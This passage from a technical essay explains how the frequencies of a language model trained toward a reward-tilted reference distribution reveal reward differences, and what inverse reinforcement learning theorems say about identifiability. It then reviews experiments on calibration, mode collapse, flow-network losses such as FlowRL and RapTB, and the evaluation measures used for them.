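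Someone with the weights can compute any of the model's probabilities, inspect its internal activations and train it further. But the weights of the finished model don't contain the reference model, which the developers may never have released. They might contain other clues, such as the small network that Zhu and colleagues train to estimate log Z. The model doesn't need that network to generate text, though, so a developer could delete it.

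| What the observer has | What they can work out | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Frequencies of common responses | How training changed them |
| Samples and the reference model | Approximate log-ratios of common responses | Whether the log-ratios follow a particular reward |
| Exact probabilities, the reference model and a candidate reward | Whether the log-ratios follow that reward, and with what τ | Where the pattern came from |
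| Weights | Any probability under the finished model, and its internal workings | The reference model and the reward, unless the developers published them |

### Why the mark should be easy to read

When a model samples from the tilted reference distribution, the log-ratios of its probability to the reference's for any two outputs differ by the reward difference divided by τ. An observer who knows the model and its reference can therefore calculate every reward difference in units of τ without seeing the reward.

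We can infer much less from a model trained simply to maximise reward. If a model always answers A, we learn that no answer earns more than A. We don't learn whether B earns the same, and C's reward could be 0.99 or −100.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that tries to infer rewards from behaviour, has made this contrast precise. It describes an agent that moves between states by choosing actions, each of which earns a reward. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the action is the next token.

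Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, so that λ plays the part of τ. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any number v(s) for each state s. They prove that there is exactly one reward function for which this policy is optimal and v(s) is the best total score obtainable from s onwards:

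f(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and γ is a discount on future rewards. The policy determines the first term, but v can be chosen freely. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards, and the policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n numbers undetermined, because an action can be frequent either for its immediate reward or for the future rewards it leads to.

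Their second theorem removes the ambiguity by using the policies of two agents with sufficiently different discounts or environments. From these policies, an observer can either determine a shared reward up to an added constant or conclude that no single reward fits both. If an agent has no entropy bonus, its policy shows only which actions are best, and a reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour.

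A similar method works for language models when the reference model is missing. Suppose developers train two models from the same reference on the same reward, one with τ = 2 and one with τ = 0.5. Subtracting one model's log-probabilities from the other's cancels the reference and leaves the reward times a constant, plus another constant. In the example, the logarithm of the A-to-C probability ratio is 2.29 for the first model and 3.79 for the second. The difference of 1.5 equals the reward gap of 1 times (1/0.5 − 1/2). The observer must be sure that the two models share a reference and a reward.

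The structure of text also makes the problem easier. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider environments with a single starting state, where each action always has the same result. They prove that an entropy-regularised policy then determines the total reward of every complete sequence of actions, up to one additive constant. A language model fits this description, since it starts from the prompt and choosing a token always appends that token. The proof uses the fact that each sequence has probability exp(total reward)/Z, so two such distributions are equal only if their total rewards differ by a constant.

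This result can fail if the environment is random. Kim and colleagues give the example of a world where the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does. An agent there would act at random whether or not one state gave extra reward, so nobody could infer the extra reward from its actions.

Even for text, an observer can't determine the rewards of individual tokens. If we lower the reward for one opening token by 1 and raise the reward for every token that can follow it by 1, the total reward for each complete response stays the same. Kim and colleagues prove that step-by-step rewards can be recovered in environments where, after some fixed number of steps, the agent could have reached any state and action. Text can't meet that condition because it never returns to an earlier state. So an observer could learn the total reward for a proof, but not how much of it came from each line.

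*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that an optimal policy, even one that uses all the best actions, determines the reward only up to changes that leave the same actions optimal. A policy that chooses actions in proportion to the exponential of their value determines the reward up to two much narrower kinds of change. One moves reward between outcomes of the same random event, which has no counterpart in text because appending a token isn't random. The other moves reward between earlier and later steps, as in the token example, and changes the total reward of every complete response to a prompt by the same amount.

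They also prove a similar result about human judges who compare pairs of behaviours. Judges who never make a mistake provide only a ranking. If judges make more mistakes when two options are close in value, their error rates also show how close the options are, so the noisy data contain more information about the reward. Occasional wrong answers from a reward-proportional model are informative for the same reason.

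These theorems assume unlimited data, a known temperature τ and behaviour that follows the assumed rule exactly. If τ is unknown, an observer can recover only the relative sizes of reward differences. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the first assumption with guarantees for finite data. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites empirical findings that rewards computed from log-ratios can generalise worse than those from a separately trained reward model.

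### Why the mark cannot show how a model was trained

The identifiability theorems begin by assuming that the agent optimises some reward in a particular way. They don't test that assumption, and they couldn't, because every policy with positive probabilities satisfies it for some reward. For a language model, the reward is easy to write down:

r(y) = τ·log( π(y)/π₀(y) )

If we put this reward into the tilted formula, π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/τ) becomes π(y) and Z is 1, so the policy is exactly the target distribution for this reward. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) calls it the policy's implicit reward and defines it for any policy that never produces a response the reference model couldn't. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, uses the implicit reward to avoid training a separate reward model.

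In the example, the model that imitated 100 people gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. At τ = 0.5, their implicit rewards are −0.09, −0.20 and 0.55. The model is an exact reward-proportional sampler for these rewards, even though the highest is for C, the wrong answer. The same is true at τ = 1 if all three rewards are doubled.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*. An energy-based model gives each complete response a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The tilted reference distribution is one such model, with score r(y)/τ + log π₀(y). A language model works token by token, but either kind of model can be converted into the other without changing any probabilities. For this to hold, the score of each next token must equal the token's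 own reward plus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the scores of everything that could follow it.

The compute needed to convert a language model into rewards grows linearly with the length of the text. Converting rewards into a language model requires summing over all possible continuations, so the compute grows exponentially. Developers who can write down the target distribution therefore still have to train a model to sample from it.

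Blondel and colleagues also prove that maximum-likelihood training has the same minimum loss for both kinds of model, and confirm this on tiny models with small vocabularies. The target of ordinary pretraining is therefore also an energy-based model, but its scores come from how often texts appear in the data, whereas in reward training they would come from a grader.

However, the proof assumes idealised models that can represent any function and training that finds the exact optimum. A real language model has to estimate the value of all possible futures from the tokens it has already seen. Blondel and colleagues state that their result leaves out optimisation and approximation errors. Two methods with the same target could leave different errors, and a test might detect the difference, but that test would depend on each method's typical errors and would not follow from the target formula.

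*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) treats supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning with a fixed reward implied by the dataset. This is useful for the paper's proofs, but if every dataset counts as a reward, imitation-trained models also count as reward-trained, and there are no longer two kinds of model to tell apart.

A developer can also reproduce the mark by ordinary imitation, because maximum-likelihood training on samples from the target minimises the forward KL to it, as GX-Chen and colleagues note. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) shows that next-token training is exact maximum likelihood for the whole sequence, so it adds no approximation. Suppose one company trains a reward-proportional model and another fine-tunes its own copy of the same reference model on a huge number of the first model's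 answers. In the ideal case, the second model ends up with the same log-ratios of 0.09, 0.09 and −1.91, though the second company never computed a reward.

The developer doesn't need a reward-proportional model to copy. They can draw 1,000 answers from the reference model, about 600 As, 300 Bs and 100 Cs, then keep every right answer and keep each C with probability e⁻², or 13.5%. About 914 answers remain, in proportions of 0.657, 0.328 and 0.015, which match the tilted reference distribution at τ = 0.5. Fine-tuning on these answers is still imitation. STaR and RAFT, two published examples of filtered fine-tuning, use a cruder filter that keeps only high-reward responses.

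If a model's log-ratios closely follow a reward, the most likely explanation is that somebody applied that reward, or a very similar one, at some stage. They might have used it to train this model, to train another model that this one imitated, or to select the training examples. An observer can't tell which from the frequencies.

### A test with the reward fixed in advance

Every model fits some reward, so a test that a model can fail needs a reward chosen before the observer looks at the log-ratios. The reward could come from an answer key, a proof checker or a published reward model. One prompt with m responses gives m log-ratios, and the law has two adjustable numbers, the slope 1/τ and the intercept, which leaves m − 2 independent checks. Another prompt with m responses adds m − 1 checks, because it has its own intercept but must have the same slope.

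For the three-answer question, the answer key gives rewards of 1, 1 and 0. A and B should therefore have the same log-ratio, and C's should be lower by 1/τ. Four models give these results:

| Model | A | B | C | A minus B | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-proportional, τ = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −1.91 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Imitator of the 100 people | −0.18 | −0.41 | 1.10 | 0.22 | −1.28 |
| Imitator of the reward-proportional model | 0.09 | 0.09 | −1.91 | 0 | 2.00 |
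| Collapsed policy (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.49 | −3.40 | −2.30 | 3.89 | 2.79 |

The imitator of the 100 people fails both checks. It gives a wrong answer the highest log-ratio, which no positive temperature could do. The collapsed policy would pass a check of whether right answers had become more common overall, but it fails this one because the probability of B, which is right, has fallen by a larger factor than that of C, which is wrong.

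One question with three answers gives an observer only one check besides the sign of the slope, and a model could pass it by luck. A second question makes the test much harder to pass. A slope of 2 means training multiplied the odds of a right answer by e², about 7.4, on every prompt. On a harder question that the reference model gets right 20% of the time, the trained model should then be right about 65% of the time. An observer can estimate τ from half the prompts and use it to predict the model's accuracy on the other half.

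A model trained to imitate human answers would rarely produce this pattern. When the writers all know the answer, the odds would rise by far more than a factor of 7.4, and when they share a misconception, the odds would fall.

A failed test is harder to interpret, because a model trained on exactly the right reward can also fail. An entropy bonus or MARA can cause this by changing the ratio of equally good answers, and so can a change to the reference model. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) replaces the fixed reference with a moving average of the model's own weights during training. It reports that this and a better KL estimate together raised a small model's score on a set of olympiad problems from 50.8% to 53.9%, so other developers have a reason to adopt both changes.

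If developers update the reference during training, the tilts can accumulate. In a simplified version with three rounds, they train to the target at τ = 0.5 each time and use the result as the next round's reference. The final model's probabilities are proportional to π₀(y)·exp(3r(y)/0.5). The log ratio of these probabilities to the original reference's has a slope of 6 against reward instead of 2, so an observer using the original reference would estimate τ at about 0.17 instead of 0.5. A remains twice as likely as B, so the check on equal rewards still works even though the estimate of τ is wrong.

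The way developers apply the KL penalty can also make that check fail. Zhang and Ba distinguish a sequence-level penalty, which counts the divergence of all later tokens against each token, from a token-level penalty, which counts only the token's own divergence. They recommend the token-level version for reasoning models. At a stable policy under that version, each token's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(q/τ), where q is the average final reward after choosing that token. The resulting distribution is not, in general, the tilted reference distribution.

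For example, suppose the reference model chooses equally between two openings. The first always leads to a right answer, and the second does so half the time. The reference model therefore gives the two right responses probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, a ratio of 2. With τ = 0.5, the sequence-level penalty keeps that ratio, while the token-level penalty gives probabilities of about 0.56 and 0.39, a ratio of 1.44. A model trained only on correctness could therefore fail the test even if its training worked perfectly.

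### Counting answers instead of responses

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, so it will almost never write the same response twice. Counting identical responses therefore won't work.

If the reward depends only on the final answer, the observer can count answers instead. Under the tilted reference, the total probability of answer a is a sum over every response that ends in it. All those responses have the same reward, so the exponential factor comes out of the sum:

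p(a) = Σ π₀(y)·exp(r(a)/τ)/Z = π₀(a)·exp(r(a)/τ)/Z

Here π₀(a) is the total probability, under the reference model, of all responses that give answer a. The law holds for answers as it does for single responses, with the same τ and Z. Someone who can only sample the two models can therefore run the test without computing the probability of any response.

By the same algebra, if the reward depends only on the final answer, responses that end in the same answer keep their relative frequencies from the reference model. Explanations that end in "3" should therefore have the same mix of methods and the same typical length before and after training. If they have become longer, either the reward depended on something besides the answer or the model isn't at this target.

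When the reward does depend on the reasoning, for instance through a penalty on length, the exponential factor for an answer is averaged over the reference model's responses that end in that answer. Suppose half of the reference model's responses ending in A are long and lose 0.2 of their reward, while those ending in B are all short. At τ = 0.5, A's factor is the average of e² and e¹·⁶, which is 6.17, compared with 7.39 for B. A's log-ratio is then 0.18 below B's although both answers are right, and this gap is nearly as large as the 0.22 gap that identified the imitator.

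Estimates from counts also have sampling error. Suppose 400 samples from a trained model contain 320 As and 80 Bs. The estimated log ratio of A to B is log(320/80), or 1.39. Its standard error is approximately the square root of 1/320 + 1/80, which is 0.125. A 95% interval runs from 1.14 to 1.63, so the true ratio of A to B is probably between 3.1 and 5.1.

To test for preserved ratios, the observer compares this log ratio with the reference model's. If 400 samples from the reference model contain 240 As, 120 Bs and 40 Cs, its log ratio is 0.69 with a standard error of 0.112. The change is also 0.69, with a standard error of the square root of 0.125² + 0.112², or about 0.168. The change is more than four standard errors from zero, so the two equally rewarded answers have not kept their ratio. Smaller changes take more samples to detect. The imitator of the 100 people moved the ratio only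 from 2 to 2.5, and the observer would need about 560 of its answers for that change to reach two standard errors, even if they knew the reference probabilities exactly.

The samples have to come from the model's own distribution. If each answer is a single token, sampling at temperature 0.7 turns a true ratio of 2 into 2.69. Using the same temperature for both models would keep the check on equal rewards valid in this case, but it would still distort the slope.

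Estimating the slope usually takes more samples than checking ratios between right answers, because it depends on wrong answers, which a good model rarely gives. In the example at τ = 0.5, 1,000 samples contain about 15 Cs. The slope has a standard error of 0.26, so τ could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.7. At τ = 0.1, C appears about once in 200,000 samples. An observer who sees no Cs in 1,000 samples can conclude little more than that C's probability is probably below 0.3% and τ is probably below about 0.28.

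At τ = 0.1, the observer can do much better by choosing questions that the reference model rarely gets right. Training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so if the reference model gets a question right once in 150 attempts, the trained model should get it wrong about once in 150. With 2,000 samples from each model, the observer would expect about 13 right answers from the reference model and 13 wrong answers from the trained model, and could estimate the slope of 10 with a standard error of about 0.4. At τ = 0.001 the factor is e¹⁰⁰⁰, and no choice of prompt makes the rare answer common enough to count in both models. Samples can then test only one part of the law, that equally rewarded answers keep their ratio.

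## Experiments where the correct frequencies are known

An ordinary prompt has too many possible responses to list, so nobody can say exactly how often each one should appear. Researchers therefore test frequency-reward calibration on small tasks, such as picking a number or writing a sum that equals 24. On most of these tasks, they can calculate the target distribution and compare it with what the model produces.

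### Early tests on GPT-J and GPT-2

Hu and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model from 2021. They gave it a prompt introducing a random integer drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. Every number should have been equally common, but the model produced some far more often than others. The KL divergence from its outputs to the uniform distribution was 3.37, the same as if it had sampled evenly from only three or four numbers.

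They fine-tuned the model separately with PPO and with a flow-network loss, then counted 512,000 numbers from each fine-tuned model. After PPO, most outputs were valid numbers, but their distribution was heavily skewed. After flow-network training, the KL divergence from uniform was 0.0000975. A perfectly uniform sampler would score about the same, because chance variation in 512,000 draws from 101 numbers gives an expected KL of 100/(2 × 512,000), or 0.0000977. If the published figure comes from those draws, the model was as close to uniform as the test could measure.

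Hu and colleagues report no imitation baseline for this task, but they note that supervised fine-tuning would also work if developers had samples from the target. The task was easy for a flow network because the answers are very short and the model could already write all of them. A similar training method did much worse in later tests on longer outputs.

Go and colleagues tried harder targets, which were distributions over whole passages of text from GPT-2. In one task, the reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability that the text was positive, with τ = 0.1. The target then multiplies each text's reference probability by the classifier's probability to the tenth power, so the multiplier for a text rated 0.9 is 357 times the multiplier for one rated 0.5. In another task, the target was the reference model's distribution restricted to texts containing a particular word. The words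 ranged from "amazing" (in about 1 in 1,000 of the model's texts) to "Wikileaks" (about 1 in 125,000).

Here the team could compute any text's weight under the target but not Z, the sum of all the weights. They estimated Z by importance sampling, which draws texts from the model, divides each text's weight by the model's probability of producing it, and averages the results. In the three-answer example with τ = 0.5, A has a weight of 4.43. If the model has collapsed to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), each sampled A contributes 4.52 to the average and each sampled B contributes 222. Over many samples, the average approaches the correct value of 6.75.

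The estimate can be badly wrong in small batches. About 36% of batches of 50 samples from the collapsed policy contain only As, and they give an estimate of 4.52. The target probability of A then appears to be 4.43/4.52, or 0.98. The policy also gives A a probability of 0.98, so a collapsed model looks perfectly calibrated. Go and colleagues averaged their estimates over models from different stages of training, which should help because the early models haven't collapsed yet.

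In the sentiment task, training on reverse KL gave by far the best reverse KL but did not reduce the other three divergences the team tracked. Training on forward KL, total variation or Jensen–Shannon reduced all four. In the word task, forward-KL training performed worst, even when measured by forward KL. At the start of training, a sampled text that contains "Wikileaks" gets a weight of 125,000 under forward KL, about 11 under Jensen–Shannon and 0.5 under total variation. The paper suggests that forward-KL training did poorly because these rare, enormous updates make it noisy.

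One of their tasks used a classifier to score how favourably GPT-2 wrote about religious groups. The scores were 0.385 for Muslims and 0.568 for Christians, and the team set 0.568 as the target average for text about Muslims. Training raised the ratio of the two scores from 0.68 to 0.80 on average, which closed less than 40% of the gap to a ratio of 1.

The differences between the divergences persisted as the team scaled GPT-2 from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Later work has focused more on the target distribution itself and has moved to tasks whose answers researchers can count.

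### Choosing between 1 and 2

GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to generate either 1 or 2 at random with equal probability and to put the number between answer tags. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They trained the model for about 500 steps with KL penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1, using both directions of KL and several random seeds.

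Most runs learned the format and reached a reward close to 1. But all but one of the ordinary runs in the main comparison ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which was more likely under the base model. With MARA, which adjusts the reward so that all good answers have equal target probability, many runs learned the format and still produced 1s and 2s almost equally often.

Under either direction of KL penalty, the target keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a base model that produces 1 often enough could explain the collapse even if training worked. If all 500 answers from a run are 1, the true share of 2s is probably below 0.6%, so for this explanation to hold, the base model would have to produce 1 more than about 165 times as often as 2. GX-Chen and colleagues don't give the base model's ratio, though anyone could estimate it from a few thousand samples.

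A simulation in the same paper shows that training can reach this kind of target. The policy was a list of 100 probabilities, all equal at the start. Two groups of options earned the same reward, but the reference distribution made one group 15 times as likely as the other. After training, the policy had the same 15-fold gap, which must have come from the KL penalty because the probabilities started out equal.

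However, the base model's preference can't explain all of the language-model runs. Every run had the same base model and equal rewards, so the target ratio of 1s to 2s was the same whatever the coefficient. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, but some settled on 2, and one run kept both answers, so the runs can't all have reached that target. The MARA results also suggest that 2s weren't extremely rare at the start, because MARA can only reward answers that the model produces.

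The most likely explanation is that the base model's preference decided the direction in most runs and training then exaggerated it.

### Why equally good answers drift apart

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes a mechanism that would do this. It considers a policy with one adjustable score per answer, trained by following the exact gradient of expected reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the current average reward. The paper proves that

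rate of change of log( π(A)/π(B) ) = π(A)·advantage(A) − π(B)·advantage(B)

An answer's score changes at a rate equal to its advantage times its probability, because the model only learns from answers it samples and samples common answers more often. In the three-answer example, A and B both start with an advantage of 0.1. A's score rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and B's at 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the gap between them widens even though they earn the same reward.

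The ratio of A to B grows only when there are wrong answers. In the example, solving the equations gives a ratio that rises from 2 to about 4 as C falls from 10% to 1%, and to about 10 when C reaches 0.1%. In theory it keeps growing without limit, but more and more slowly.

The paper says its equation holds with or without a KL penalty in training, as long as the objective remains expected return. But a KL penalty changes the objective, and the new optimum keeps the ratio at 2. The pull towards that optimum can be very weak. At τ = 0.001, with a ratio of 10 and C at 0.1%, the push away from the target is still about three times as strong as the pull back, so a run that stops after a few hundred steps could easily end far from its target.

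This would explain the pattern in the number-choice experiment. Whichever answer is more likely while the model is still learning the format becomes even more likely. That would usually be 1, but random sampling early in training could sometimes make 2 more likely.

The paper's remedy, inverse probability scaling, is to divide each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. An outcome here is a final answer, however the model reached it. The division cancels the factor that favoured common answers, and each answer's score then changes at the rate

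r(i) − π(i) · Σ r(k)

where the sum runs over the rewards of all the answers. In the example the sum is 2, so the rates are 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 for A, 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 for B and 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 for C. The changes stop when π(i) = r(i)/Σ r(k), which is sampling in literal proportion to reward, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The paper also proves that training under these idealised conditions always converges to that distribution.

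The expected scaled reward is the same for any policy that gives every answer nonzero probability, because Σ π(i)·r(i)/π(i) equals Σ r(i). Training can still change the policy because the algorithm treats the denominator as a constant when it computes the gradient.

The method estimates each outcome's probability from a group of samples. If a group of ten has six As, three Bs and one C, each A gets a scaled reward of 1/0.6 = 1.67, each B gets 3.33 and C gets 0. The group average is 2, so the update pushes A and C down and B up. A minimum value for the estimated probability prevents extreme scaled rewards. An answer missing from the group gets no push.

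The first test was a grid on which a policy starts in one corner and moves along one axis at a time until it stops. Stopping earns a reward that depends on the cell, and several separate regions share the highest reward. The paper compares inverse scaling with GRPO and with FlowRL, the flow-network method of Zhu and colleagues, all with an entropy bonus. On the two-dimensional grid, GRPO and FlowRL collapsed onto one of the four best regions, at a reported distance of 0.028 from the target. Inverse scaling covered all four and reached 0.003. On the four-dimensional grid, inverse scaling had a much smaller advantage, 0.00037 against 0.00052.

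These distances are sums of absolute differences in probability, or twice the total variation distance. A policy stuck in one of four equally good regions should have a sum of at least 1.5, so the published figures are presumably averages per cell.

The grid may also be unfair to FlowRL. Its loss is the version for text, which has no term for the number of ways to reach an outcome. On a two-dimensional grid, a policy can reach the cell six steps along each axis in 924 orders, but the cell one step along each axis in only two. The published loss would therefore favour distant cells even if it worked perfectly.

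A more relevant test for language models used HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have a known list of right answers. Gemma-3 4B, an open model from Google, received a reward of 1 for every right answer. The table gives the share of the known right answers that appeared in each trained model's samples.

| Puzzle | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
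| Block structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These differences are large, but they measure coverage and not calibration, since a model could find every answer and still give one a hundred times as often as another. All three methods also had a KL penalty towards the original model, so even perfect training with inverse scaling wouldn't have given every answer exactly the same probability. The results were sensitive to settings. The 43.9% for causal graphs was the best of 15 combinations of group size and minimum probability, and groups of four gave 17.6%, hardly better than GRPO. There was no imitation baseline, although the known answer lists would have made one easy to train.

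The paper's last experiment isolates the effect of having many paths to the same outcome. Two outcomes earned equal rewards, but 35 paths led to the first and 7 to the second. With an entropy bonus that treats every path alike, the optimal policy would reach the first outcome in 35/42 of samples, or 83%. GRPO with an entropy bonus reached it in nearly 100%, so that optimum explains only part of the collapse. Inverse scaling kept the two outcomes about equally common, but the policy still used only a few of the available paths to each.

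Like MARA, inverse scaling moves the ratio of A to B from 2 towards 1, so a model trained with it would fail a test for preserved ratios.

### How flow networks miss their own target

A flow network's target spreads probability over all the good outcomes, but the model may not learn that target if some of those outcomes never appear in its training samples. Suppose the collapsed policy in the three-answer example produces only As during a stretch of training. If the model's estimate of Z settles at 4.52, the trajectory balance loss on A is exactly zero. The correct value is 6.75, but samples of A alone don't show the error.

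*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Laajil and colleagues, 2026) shows how long this can last, using a chain of 100 states. At each state the policy either stops and collects that state's reward or moves on to the next. The reward is 101 at the first and last states and 1 at the others, for a total of 300, so a correct policy stops at the first state with probability 101/300, about 0.337. A policy that had learned every state except the last would stop at the first state with probability 101/199, about 0.51.

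If the policy initially has a 50% chance of moving on at each step, its chance of reaching the far end is below 1 in 10²⁹. It soon learns that stopping immediately gives a high reward, which makes reaching the far end even less likely. Training on the policy's own samples took about 190,000 attempts to find the last state, and the policy still had not converged after 200,000.

Malek and colleagues found the same problem on grids with high rewards near the corners. Ordinary trajectory balance did equally badly on a 32-by-32 grid and a 144-by-144 grid. The reported error fell from 0.00146 to 0.0000723 only because the average was taken over more cells. Multiplying each figure by the number of cells gives 1.50 for both grids, which is exactly the total difference for a policy that has found one of four equally good regions and never produces the other three.

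Their solution is a second flow network that earns extra reward for finding places where the first has a high loss. The first network then trains on a mixture of samples from both networks. This brought the total difference down to about 0.05 on both grids. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) also warns that a flow network with simple random exploration may sample too often from a region it already fits well and misrepresent other likely regions.

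In *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, Wang, Lu and Wang (2026) used an arithmetic task to show that language models have similar trouble. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to combine digits and operators into expressions that equal 24. A correct expression earned a reward of 1 and any other earned 0. The published coverage figures imply about 6,400 correct expressions, few enough for the team to compare the model's output with the full list.

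The experiments varied both the loss and the method for choosing old samples to train on again. The usual method favours samples with high rewards. SubM, the paper's own method, also selects for variety in content and length. A third method, called an oracle, draws examples from the full list of correct expressions. The table gives some of the results.

| Stored examples | Loss | Different correct expressions | Accuracy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
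|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reward | Trajectory balance | 5 | 100% | 1.30 | 11.40 |
| High reward | RapTB | 247 | 99.1% | 0.56 | 4.48 |
| SubM | Trajectory balance | 642 | 99.6% | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| SubM | Subtrajectory balance | 331 | 6.1% | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| SubM | RapTB | 1,337 | 99.4% | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Full list | Trajectory balance | 5,198 | 91.9% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Full list | RapTB | 5,221 | 94.5% | 0.05 | 0.06 |

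With the usual stored examples, the model trained with trajectory balance always produced correct expressions, but only about five different ones. With stored examples from the full list, a model trained with the same loss produced more than 5,000, so most of the failure came from the examples used in training. Developers wouldn't have such a list for a new problem, and if they did, they could train the model to imitate it.

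PPO and GRPO each found one correct expression, with accuracies of 0.3% and 0.2%. They had barely learned the task, so their results are weak evidence about whether reward maximisation would have preserved variety.

Wang and colleagues divide the failures of language-model flow networks into prefix collapse and length bias. In prefix collapse, most outputs share nearly the same opening. The reward arrives only at the end of a text, and many texts start with the same tokens. When a few high-reward texts dominate training, training on each one makes their shared opening more probable, and the model rarely samples other openings. Choosing stored examples by reward makes this worse, because the model keeps training on the same high-reward texts.

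The proposed remedy, RapTB, keeps the trajectory balance loss and adds a second loss that compares each unfinished text with the empty start. This second loss credits an unfinished text with rewards found later along the same sequence, so the model gets feedback on its early choices. The second loss usually isn't zero when the model matches the target exactly, so perfectly optimising RapTB would leave the model slightly off target. This error shrinks as the weight on the second loss decreases.

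Length bias means that outputs are systematically too short or too long. When the model wrote molecules as text, 60% of the outputs from trajectory balance were at most two tokens long, compared with 13% from RapTB. This evidence is weaker than the arithmetic results because nobody knows the correct lengths. The target for molecules also includes the reference model's probability, which could favour short outputs. SubM also complicates the comparison because it deliberately selects examples of different lengths.

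Subtrajectory balance had the opposite problem. It applies the balance condition to every stretch of a text as well as to the whole, so each unfinished text counts as a possible ending. The loss uses the model's stopping probabilities only as differences between two points in the text, so lowering them all together can leave it almost unchanged. In the arithmetic runs with the usual stored examples, the logarithm of the stopping probability fell to about −80, and only 23% of the outputs were correct. On the molecule task, the problem persisted in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

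Hu and colleagues had combined a version of subtrajectory balance with stored examples in their own method. Their near-perfect result with random numbers therefore doesn't show that this combination works when the model must also learn when to stop.

### Measures of fit and how they can mislead

In the arithmetic results, subtrajectory balance with SubM had the best forward and reverse KL scores of the three losses, even though 94% of its outputs were wrong. Wrong expressions have zero probability under the target, so counting them fully would make the reverse KL infinite. The published scores must have been calculated without them or with their effect reduced, so the scores need to be read alongside accuracy. Coverage can also be misleading. With SubM, RapTB found twice as many correct expressions as trajectory balance, but its frequencies were further from the target as measured by forward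 KL.

Total variation distance counts every error in probability equally. A distance of 0.1 means that the model would match the target if it moved 10% of its probability to other outputs. Its drawback is that estimating it accurately takes many samples. If a perfect sampler draws 6,400 times from 6,400 equally likely expressions, about 37% of the expressions won't appear, and the total variation distance between the counts and the target will be about 0.37. Reducing that to 0.04 takes roughly 640,000 draws.

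When there are too many outputs to count, researchers often compute the correlation between log probability and log reward on a test set. For a flow network whose target is proportional to R, a perfect model's points lie on a line with slope 1, so the correlation is 1. For the tilted reference distribution, the equivalent check compares log-ratios with rewards.

A correlation doesn't depend on the slope of the line, so a researcher also needs to check the slope to detect a wrong temperature. In the three-answer example, the ideal policies for τ = 2 and τ = 0.5 both have a perfect correlation between log-ratio and reward, but the τ = 2 policy gives the wrong answer about four times as often.

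The choice of test set matters even more. Suppose a model reproduces the target's relative frequencies on half of the correct answers but never produces the other half, which should get half of the probability. If the test set comes from the model's own samples, the correlation is perfect even though the total variation distance is 0.5. A test set drawn from the target would reveal the problem, but sampling from the target is the task the model was supposed to learn.

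*When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) is partly about this weakness in evaluation. The researchers examine how much violating the balance conditions distorts the distribution that a flow network samples from. They also propose a measure that is practical to compute, and in their experiments it was a better guide to correctness than the popular evaluation methods.

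Some flow networks can't match their target distribution. *Analyzing GFlowNets* (2024) gives simple combinations of building steps and rewards that make a flow network for graphs fail. Da Silva and colleagues trace a similar limit to graph neural networks, which can't tell certain graphs apart. Neither limit applies to text in principle, because a language model with enough capacity can match any distribution over strings.

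A test for language models can avoid some of these problems by using a list of outputs chosen in advance, including good ones that the model rarely produces. The researcher computes the model's probability for each output, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one over the list and rescales the target's weights the same way. They can then calculate the total variation distance between the two distributions without knowing Z. This detects both a wrong slope and a missing answer, but only among the listed outputs, so the researcher also has to sample from the model to see how much of its output the list covers.

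## Training runs on mathematics and code

In competition mathematics the reward is simple, because a program can compare a model's final answer with the answer key. But correct solutions run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so teams can't count them as they can on small tasks. Instead, they mostly report accuracy and some measure of how varied the solutions are. Teams have also altered the loss to keep long training runs stable, which changes the distribution the model is trained to match.

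### FlowRL's loss, step by step

FlowRL, the method of Zhu and colleagues, starts from the trajectory balance loss with the tilted reference distribution as its target. For a response y that is L tokens long, the version used in training is

loss(y) = w · ( log Z + (1/L)·log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) − r̂(y)/τ )²

with τ = 1/15.

The small network that estimates log Z has three layers. It takes as input the language model's final-layer activations, averaged over the prompt's tokens. It starts from random weights and trains alongside the policy.

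FlowRL normalises the reward r̂ by group, as GRPO does. It subtracts the average reward of the eight responses to a prompt and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards.

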